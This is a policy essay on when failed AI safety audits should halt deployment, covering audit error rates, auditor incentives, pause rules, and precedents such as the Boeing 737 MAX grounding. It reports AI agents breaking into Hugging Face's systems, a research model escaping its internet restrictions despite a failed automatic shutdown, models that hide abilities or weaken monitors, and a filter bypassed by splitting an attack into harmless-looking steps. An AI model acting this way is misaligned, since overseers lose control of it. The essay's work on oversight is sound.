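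More frequent audits produce more false alarms. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a developer's work would fail their audit, 17 randomly chosen audits, which they call a modest quarterly budget, would find at least one failure 99 per cent of the time. But if auditors wrongly failed 10 per cent of sound work, a developer whose work was all sound would still fail at least one audit in about 83 per cent of quarters (1 − 0.9¹⁷). They would limit the harm from false alarms by pausing only the systems that depend on the failed work and by allowing appeals. They would also increase penalties after repeated failures, but such a rule would have to allow for the number of audits.

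### Irreversible harm and a second audit

Irreversible harm can justify a halt even when the audit is probably wrong. Suppose that halting the chatbot for two weeks would cost everyone concerned a total of $100 million. If the chatbot has the fault, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will use it in those two weeks to cause a $100 billion disaster, so halting a faulty chatbot would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm. If 5 per cent of systems have such a fault, a halt is worthwhile when that average exceeds about $340 million, which it does here. The threshold rises to about $1.3 billion if 1 per cent of systems have the fault, and the halt is then not worthwhile on these figures.

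Two experts who disagreed about how common serious faults are could therefore accept every finding in the audit and still disagree about the halt. A cautious regulator might still halt the chatbot in the second case, because a developer can release a model after a needless pause, but nobody can undo the disaster. This argument for caution is strongest when a short delay would reveal something, and weaker for a long halt during which nobody learns anything new.

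The sum is much smaller for harm that people can repair. If the hiring tool unfairly rejects some applicants while a second auditor checks the finding, the vendor can keep the applicants' records and employers can reconsider those applicants later. Some will have lost a job they needed, but that harm rarely justifies halting the tool before the second auditor has confirmed the fault.

A quick second audit can show much more reliably whether a system that failed its first audit has a serious fault. If the second auditor has the same error rates and makes unrelated mistakes, a system that fails both audits has a 77 per cent chance of a serious fault in the first example and 39 per cent in the second. The chatbot was not worth halting after one failure, but a second failure would justify halting it for a further two weeks, because the harm would need to exceed only about $255 million.

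A second audit would also shorten the halt for most sound systems that wrongly failed the first. Suppose a developer needs 90 days to show that its system is sound or to repair it. Halting all 95 wrongly failed systems for that long would lose 8,550 days of service. If a second audit took two weeks and released the systems that passed, the loss would fall to about 2,050 days. However, 8 of the 40 faulty systems that failed the first audit would pass the second and return to use.

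These gains shrink if the second auditor repeats the first one's mistakes, which is likely if both use the same tests. If half of the wrongly failed systems failed again, the chance that a system failing both audits has a fault would be about 40 per cent, not 77. The second auditor should therefore choose its own methods. It should also examine the current version of the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A failing result can also be out of date, because the developer may have repaired the fault before the report arrives.

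### Who has to prove what?

"Failing an audit" can mean that the auditor found a danger, or that the developer did not convince the auditor that the system was safe. The difference matters most when there is no agreed way to measure a risk. Poor measurement then lets dangerous models through if the auditor must prove danger, but keeps safe ones off the market if the developer must prove safety.

"The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits" would make the developer responsible for showing, in a safety case, that the risk is below a defined limit. The essay acknowledges that nobody has settled what probability of what harm should block a release, or how to set standards for abilities that evaluators can't yet measure reliably. But it argues that aviation, medicine and nuclear power also lacked mature safety science at the start, and that the pressure to meet regulators' standards produced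 it.

This reply is partly convincing, because a developer that can't sell its model until it has good evidence will spend more on finding some. But aviation regulators learned from crashes which standards worked, whereas a model that hides its abilities might do serious damage without any such warning. Putting the burden on developers would also cause more false alarms. Suppose it raised the share of faulty systems that fail from 80 to 95 per cent, and the share of sound ones that fail from 10 to 40 per cent. A failing system would then have only an 11 per cent chance of a serious fault, so the harm from a fault would have to be nine times the cost of a halt to justify one. That could still be acceptable for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be excessive for the hiring tool.

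Any rule that lets an audit halt deployment depends on having enough examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a release gate run through the US government's AI testing centre could be enforced only to the extent that the centre kept pace with every frontier release. Sexton wants Congress to give the centre at least $100 million a year. Without enough examiners, developers would face delays unrelated to the safety of their models, and officials would come under pressure to approve models without adequate review.

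### Customers and rivals

The same audit finding can justify blocking a release but not shutting down a service, because a shutdown is more disruptive. Existing customers can keep using the old model if a new one is blocked, but withdrawing a model they already use may break the products they have built on it. The developer can reduce that disruption by restoring an earlier version or disabling one feature, provided that the earlier version or the remaining features don't share the fault.

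Customers may also switch to a rival whose system is no safer. If half of the harm would move to another faulty chatbot, the halt prevents only half as much. In the 5 per cent example, the harm from the original chatbot would then have to be about 6.8 times the cost, rather than 3.4.

Critics argue that a halt would help rivals it didn't cover. Olson reports that few people expect China to cooperate with a voluntary pause, and that most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese start-ups. Critics also argue that regulation would help the leading American developers. The White House adviser David Sacks has dismissed the push for oversight as regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead.

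Sacks and Gurley's argument is stronger against a general pause than against a halt after a failed audit. If every leading developer faces the same audit, one that fails loses ground to those that pass, so all of them have a reason to build safer models. "The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits" proposes auditing the ten to twelve largest developers, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and exempting start-ups and academics. It would extend the rule if a smaller developer built a model with dangerous abilities or released a capable open-weight model.

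Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. A US regulator can stop a Chinese company from selling a chatbot in the United States, but not from publishing weights that anyone can download. The essay argues that American companies are driving the race and that neither government gains from an uncontrollable system. That may be right about loss of control, but is less persuasive about misuse, because a criminal who could no longer use a halted American model could turn to an open Chinese one if it was good enough.

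### What high stakes do to auditors

If failing an audit halts deployment, the company has far more at stake and so more reason to influence the auditor's opinion. Suppose a client pays an auditor $1 million a year and would normally stay for five years. If a critical report only embarrasses the client, perhaps one client in five would leave over it, so the auditor's expected loss is $1 million. If the report halts the client's main product, almost every client would leave, and the expected loss rises to about $5 million. If an overseer has a 20 per cent chance of catching a softened report, the penalty needed to keep the auditor honest rises from $5 million to about $25 million, which many small auditors couldn't pay.

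In the Gujarat audits, exceeding the dust limit had legal consequences. Under the old rules, auditors reported levels just below the limit far more often than such levels occurred. Their reports became far more truthful under the new rules, even though the regulator could still shut off a plant's utilities. High stakes therefore don't have to corrupt auditors, as long as the company can't choose or dismiss them and someone checks their work.

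Most current proposals let the company choose its verifier. According to an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have good reasons to do good work, since developers would avoid a slow or incompetent one and the government could revoke the licence of a biased one. But a developer has even more reason to avoid a strict verifier than a slow one, so competition may reward leniency as well as skill. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, also warns that verifiers paid by developers could become rubber stamps.

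The risk is greater if auditors don't need licences. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let evaluators register without meeting licensing standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, one of the draft's critics, said that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

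In the earlier calculation, leniency would make a failed audit more credible but let more faulty systems pass. Suppose that the threat of a halt makes auditors fail only the clearest cases, so they catch 40 per cent of faulty systems and wrongly fail 2 per cent of sound ones. A system that fails now has about a 51 per cent chance of being faulty. But 30 of the 50 faulty systems pass, up from 10, and the chance that a passing system has a serious fault rises from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. A review of the halts alone would not show this increase.

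Some auditors would err the other way and fail systems that should pass. An official who gets the blame for a disaster, but not for a useful product that never appears, has a reason to keep saying no. Sexton notes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, or even decades if the rules are too strict. An auditor's bias probably depends on who can punish the auditor, so an overseer should check for wrongful failures as well as wrongful passes.

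Companies would also change their behaviour if a damaging test result could stop a release. Managers might avoid running the test, leave doubts out of written records, or show the auditor less. Bodkin and colleagues propose protecting staff from discipline or poor performance reviews after a failed audit, so that individuals have less reason to hide problems, but this does little to change the company's own incentive to hide them. "The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits" adds protection for whistleblowers, rewards for outsiders who find faults that auditors missed, and criminal liability for false safety cases. These measures would make concealment riskier, and the rewards would also provide an ongoing check on the auditors.

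### A power open to abuse

A government that can halt models for safety can also halt them for other reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company shut out every customer to be sure of complying. Sexton says the order followed another company's discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards, not a systematic evaluation. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and it issued no such order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable.

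The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the order may have been legitimate, but warns that secret rules would let a president give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's release while approving one from a rival his family had invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect either if the rules were secret.

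Neither critic rejects such a power outright. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Sexton would make every block time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible. Sexton also points out that the government already has a veto in practice. A law that tied halts to published criteria and an auditor's finding would leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now, though they could still choose which auditors to license.

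A court could provide a further check. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* praises the original FRONTIER bill for letting a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier finds too dangerous. Anthropic's draft also relies on a court but sets a much stricter test. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other agency could suspend a model.

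In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Much of the problem is the word "imminent". In the chatbot example, a halt was worthwhile even though a real fault had only a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster within two weeks, and few judges would call that imminent. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the draft's wording on state laws. A better compromise would let officials halt a model for a few days on an auditor's finding, then require a court's approval to extend the halt.

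### Which failures justify a halt?

The case for halting deployment is strongest when a developer has left a known fault unrepaired. The developer has had time to contest the finding, so a false alarm is less likely, and it has kept earning money from the faulty system. If the fault could cause severe or irreversible harm, deployment should stop until someone independent has confirmed the repair. For a lesser fault, such as a modest bias in the hiring tool, the regulator could start with a daily fine and halt the tool if the vendor still did nothing.

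A new finding that a system is unsafe should prompt a quick second audit. Deployment should stop in the meantime if the possible harm is irreversible and large enough to pass the cost test. Otherwise the system can stay in use, with the risky feature disabled where possible. Bodkin and colleagues similarly stop a release when an important part of the work fails, but work that fails in a less critical part can be given a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement.

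Refusing an audit can be evidence that a system is faulty, though it isn't proof. Suppose that half of the 50 developers with faulty systems refuse because they expect to fail, and that 2 per cent of the 950 with sound systems refuse for other reasons. The refusals would then cover 25 faulty systems and 19 sound ones, so a system whose developer refused would have about a 57 per cent chance of a serious fault, almost twice that of a system that had failed an audit. The real proportions are unknown, but developers with something to hide surely have more reason to refuse.

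A halt after a refusal also does less harm to an honest developer than a halt after a failed audit, because the developer can end it by letting the auditor in. If refusing carried a lighter penalty than failing, every developer that expected to fail would refuse. To avoid this, Bodkin and colleagues put work on hold when an audit meeting does not take place in time, and apply the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting happens. This is the right rule for a frontier model that could do catastrophic harm. A neutral person should first confirm that the developer really is refusing, since it may have offered a safe alternative to handing over trade secrets or been unable to find a qualified auditor.

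A missed form is different because developers of sound and faulty systems probably forget forms about equally often. The chance of a serious fault would stay at 5 per cent, so a halt would be justified only if the fault would do at least 20 times as much harm as the halt. The missing form itself would not endanger the chatbot's users, and the company could send it in that afternoon, so a reminder and then a fine are enough. The same goes for a report that is two weeks late, although a company that keeps missing new deadlines should eventually be treated as if it had refused. If the missing document is the record of a required safety test, the regulator should first find out whether the company ran the test. A company that only lost the record can repeat the test, but one that never ran it has released a system without knowing whether it is safe, and should have to halt deployment until it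 knows.

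## How would a pause rule work in practice?

A regulator that waits until a system fails its audit to decide how to respond will be negotiating with a company that is losing money. A pause rule settles the main questions in advance: which findings trigger a pause, who orders it, what has to stop and for how long, how the company can appeal, and what it must prove before restarting.

### Triggers

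A good trigger is easy to recognise without a long argument, such as "more than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get working attack code succeed" rather than "the chatbot is unsafe". Numerical limits like this cover only dangers that someone has learned to measure, so a rule also needs to rely on an auditor's reasoned finding where no limit exists. An official should have to agree with that finding before deployment is paused, because it is more open to dispute than a number.

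The rule should also say what happens when nobody is sure whether a problem is real. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its own research in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that monitoring software is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. Pausing when in doubt makes sense for a research job, which the company can restart later with little loss. Pausing a public service with millions of users on the same basis would be much harder to defend, given how many alarms may be false.

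### Who gives the order?

In most fields, examiners do not also impose penalties. A financial auditor can give a company's accounts an adverse opinion, but a regulator or stock exchange decides whether its shares keep trading. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to ground the planes.

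This division makes sense partly because an auditor may be able to show that the chatbot helps attackers, but has no special skill in judging whether a hospital can manage without it. Engineers also speak more freely to someone who can't shut down their project. A forced halt takes away a company's income, so the person who orders it should be accountable to the public and the courts, and a private audit firm isn't. A second reader may also notice a mistake before it does damage.

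Food inspectors are a partial exception, since in many places they can close a filthy kitchen immediately. But they are public officials, the danger is usually visible, and closing one restaurant for a few days affects few people.

A company's board can act faster than a regulator and can see all the confidential evidence, but it has a duty to the company. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* puts the decision even closer to the people who would lose from a pause. An advisory group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. A court is more independent than a company's board or leadership, but it is slow, and few judges could assess a safety case without help.

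In the most workable arrangement, the auditor sends the finding to the board and the regulator at the same time. The board can stop the system at once. If it doesn't, the regulator can order a halt of up to seven days, which only a court can extend.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for government testing of frontier models and a power to block them. According to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power but thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgement calls. He is probably right, so the rule should at least name the official who decides and require written reasons.

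### A ladder of responses

A pause need not switch everything off. A regulator can choose from several responses of increasing severity.

| Response | When it fits | What customers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by a deadline | The harm is small or repairable | The whole service |
| Restricted use | The danger comes from one feature or one group of users | Everything else |
| Return to an earlier version | The fault arrived with an update | The older version |
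| Suspension | The fault is severe and no safe version exists | Nothing until someone independent confirms the repair |
| Withdrawal | No repair works, or the company won't make one | Nothing, permanently |

The regulator should be able to skip steps on the ladder. If the chatbot and its earlier versions can all guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the regulator should start with suspension. At any step, it can also stop the company from signing up new customers or releasing a new version. That does little harm to existing customers and keeps the problem from spreading.

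Returning to an earlier version is often the best compromise, but only if that version still works. Developers retire old models to free computing power, and customers' software may depend on features the old version lacks. A pause rule should require developers to keep the last version that passed an audit ready to run.

### Length, appeal and restart

An emergency order should expire unless someone renews it, and each renewal should state what proof is still missing. Otherwise a pause could continue just because officials are busy. If the regulator misses its deadline for examining a repair, a hiring tool could go back into service automatically, but a model that might cause mass deaths should stay off while the regulator pays a licensed outsider to examine the repair.

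Appeals also need two timelines. If the company says that the auditor tested the wrong version or used the wrong settings, a technician can check that within a day. A dispute over whether the finding matters needs a panel with technical members and perhaps two weeks, and trade secrets should be discussed in a closed hearing. If the possible harm is irreversible, the pause should continue during the appeal.

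The proof required for a restart should match the original finding. Suppose the limit is that no more than a share p of attack attempts may succeed. If the auditor makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the result supports a rate below p with 95 per cent confidence when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3 / p

If the limit is one successful attack in 1,000 attempts, the auditor needs about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to show that the repaired system probably meets it. If one attempt succeeds, the auditor needs about 4,750 attempts in total. A hundred failed attempts in a row would show only that the success rate is probably below 3 per cent. Even 3,000 provide little evidence about kinds of attack that the auditor didn't try, so the company should also have to explain what caused the fault and why the repair removes it.

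Companies' own restart conditions can be looser than they seem. According to a July article in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume once it had written the standards, before showing that it met them. Elsewhere, the framework does require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development. A regulator would need to make restarting depend on that second requirement.

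### One failed audit, from finding to restart

Suppose the chatbot company releases an update with a tool that runs code. An auditor makes 1,000 attempts to get working attack code from it, and 40 succeed, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000.

On day 1, the auditor sends the finding and the transcripts to the company and the regulator. The company replies that the auditor must have switched off a filter, but the logs show that the test ran with the normal settings. On day 2, the regulator orders restricted use. The company has to disable the new tool and may not accept new customers.

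By day 4, the auditor has repeated the test without the tool, and 12 of 1,000 attempts still succeed, so the tool was only part of the problem. The regulator orders a return to the previous version, which blocked all 3,000 attempts at its last audit. Some business customers complain that their products no longer work properly, but the chatbot remains available to everyone.

On day 8, a court extends the order by 30 days. The company appeals, arguing that anyone could find such code online. On day 12, the panel rejects this argument because several of the attacks exploited flaws that had no public code. On day 16, a second auditor tests the updated version with different prompts and reports that 31 of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

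The company traces the fault by day 30. The update had made the model better at dividing a task into harmless-looking steps, and the filter checked each step separately. A new filter reads the whole conversation. The auditor spends a week on 3,000 fresh attempts, none of which succeeds, and on day 38 the regulator lets the company offer the repaired version to 5 per cent of its customers. A week later, all its customers get it. The auditor tests it again after three months.

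The regulator should have suspended the chatbot if the company had refused to restore the old version on day 4, and permanently withdrawn the updated version if no repair had worked. The dates are optimistic for a first case, since METR's reviews of risk reports took months. They would be achievable only if the auditors already had access and the court had a judge on call.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

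Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty flight-control software had pushed the nose down in both cases. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019. The FAA followed two days later and kept it grounded for 20 months.

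The 737 MAX returned to service in stages. The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, but its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required airlines to correct each existing plane, train their pilots and carry out maintenance before flying it. The FAA also had to approve each American airline's revised training programme (AIN, *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max*, 2020). The FAA said that other countries' aviation authorities had carried out "collaborative and independent reviews" (FlightGlobal, 2020), which mattered because the FAA had approved the original design.

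The case shows that a regulator can stop a major product for well over a year and demand proof of a specific repair. It also shows the danger of waiting for certainty, since the second crash came more than four months after the first. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, the FAA grounded only the planes with that kind of panel, for about 20 days.

A pause would be easier for AI in one way, because a developer can replace a chatbot's software in minutes, whereas airlines had to change hundreds of planes. It would be harder in two other ways. Investigators could trace the crashes to a particular system and test the correction against established standards, but no comparable standards exist for showing that a language model no longer hides an ability. Airlines could also fly other planes that regulators had good reason to trust, while a rival chatbot may share the same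 fault.

### Companies whose auditors nobody can inspect

For years, Chinese authorities did not let the PCAOB, the American body that oversees audit firms, fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed in December 2020, required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

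The threat seems to have worked. In August 2022, the PCAOB reached an agreement with the Chinese authorities, and its inspectors went to Hong Kong that autumn. In December, it announced that it had obtained full access. By then, the SEC had identified more than 100 companies at risk of a trading ban under the act, but it had not had to ban any of them. Several large state-owned Chinese companies had left the New York exchange voluntarily. Inspectors first reviewed eight audits by two firms and found seven deficient, which suggests that insisting on access was worthwhile.

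This law is the best precedent for halting a product over a refusal of access, since it didn't require anyone to prove that a company's accounts were false. Its long notice period gave both governments time to negotiate, but would be far too long for fast-changing frontier models. The law also put pressure on companies that couldn't grant access themselves because their government blocked it. An AI developer usually controls its own logs and offices, so a much shorter deadline would be fair.

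### Italy's stop on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an order that took ChatGPT offline in the country. It had found that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on Italians' data and did not check users' ages. In April, the authority published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The company had until the end of September to introduce a fuller system of age checks.

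The pause was short largely because OpenAI knew from that list what it had to do, and the authority let the service return before all the long-term measures were complete. The order also showed that one country can halt a popular chatbot within days, at least for people who don't disguise their location.

However, the conditions mostly concerned notices, forms and users' rights over their data. OpenAI could meet them without changing the model's capabilities, and the authority could check many of them by looking at the website. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would need the sort of testing described above, and a halt in one country would do little to protect that country from attackers abroad.

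### The pauses of 2026

Frontier developers have recently paused some of their own work, which gives better evidence of what is technically feasible. No outside audit triggered any of these pauses, and they mainly affected development, not products already on the market.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It also held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

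A broader pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. A research model had found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It was to confirm that its fixes worked and run more adversarial tests before restarting. It abandoned the run in which the model escaped and planned a new one. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the public API kept working.

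The incident also exposed a weakness in the August rule. The alarm sounded within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the rule covered that run, staff should have paused it within about 45 minutes of the escape. A pause rule therefore needs regular drills to test whether the stop mechanism works.

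OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for stopping research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. A lack of technical means is therefore a poor excuse for ignoring an order to halt. Such a system does not speed up the decision, which was slow for Boeing in 2018 and could be slow for AI too.

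Outsiders had little part in the restart. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The announcement came three weeks after the pause had ended. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A regulator could adopt this requirement and have someone other than the developer judge the documents.

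Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company has also paused some model launches.

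In the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay. This is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI down. It applies less to a pause after a failed audit, which is meant to keep a particular fault from doing harm while the company repairs it, and six weeks could be ample time for that.

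The company chose when each of these pauses began and ended. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions. OpenAI wants common standards for when development should slow or stop, as Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

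### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order can recall every copy, and people who already have the weights can keep using them. A regulator can still block further releases, make the developer stop offering the model through its own service, and ask hosting sites to remove the files. It can also warn likely victims, for example by telling software makers which flaws the model is good at finding.

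The audit therefore has to come before the weights are published. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, while it can still be rolled back, and publish the weights only if no serious fault appears. Users would lose some privacy and control in the meantime, so this should apply only to models with dangerous abilities. Lehane says that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, which suggests that few of them would have to wait.

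### Services that people depend on

A hospital may use the chatbot to summarise patients' records, and a government office may use it to process benefit claims. Switching it off without warning could delay treatment or payments, so the regulator should consider whether the fault matters for each use. A weakness that helps cyberattackers is a poor reason to stop a hospital from summarising records, because its staff are not using the chatbot for attacks. The hospital should not get an exemption, however, if the chatbot invents drug doses, since those errors could reach patients.

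Exemptions should be drawn up before any pause, with named users and tighter monitoring, because large customers will claim to be essential once a pause begins. Hospitals and public offices should also keep a way to work without the system and practise using it, as they already do for power cuts. Governments also have a conflict of interest, since officials may hesitate to suspend a model that their own department relies on. In those cases, an independent panel or a court should decide whether to suspend it.

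### Use inside the company

A ban on public release still lets the developer use the model internally. If an audit finds that a model tries to weaken the company's monitors, the pause also has to cover use by the company's own engineers. OpenAI's September pause shows that a developer can stop such use without shutting down its products. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block internal training and use, not just commercial releases.

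Enforcing a pause on internal use is harder, because no customer would notice a breach. Embedded evaluators could check the records of a system like Control Room against the company's computing logs and report any job that used the suspended model. The order would still have to allow some supervised tests, since engineers can't repair a model they are forbidden to run. Those tests should run on isolated computers, with a stated purpose and a limit on computing power.

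Pausing one internal model would also slow the company's research less than its managers might fear. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to study a rule requiring developers to wait before using each new model for AI research. In their simulation, waiting 14 days each time delayed superintelligence by about 37 days, because researchers kept using the previous model, which was only slightly weaker. Similarly, a developer whose newest model fails an audit could usually go back to the previous one, unless it has the same fault.
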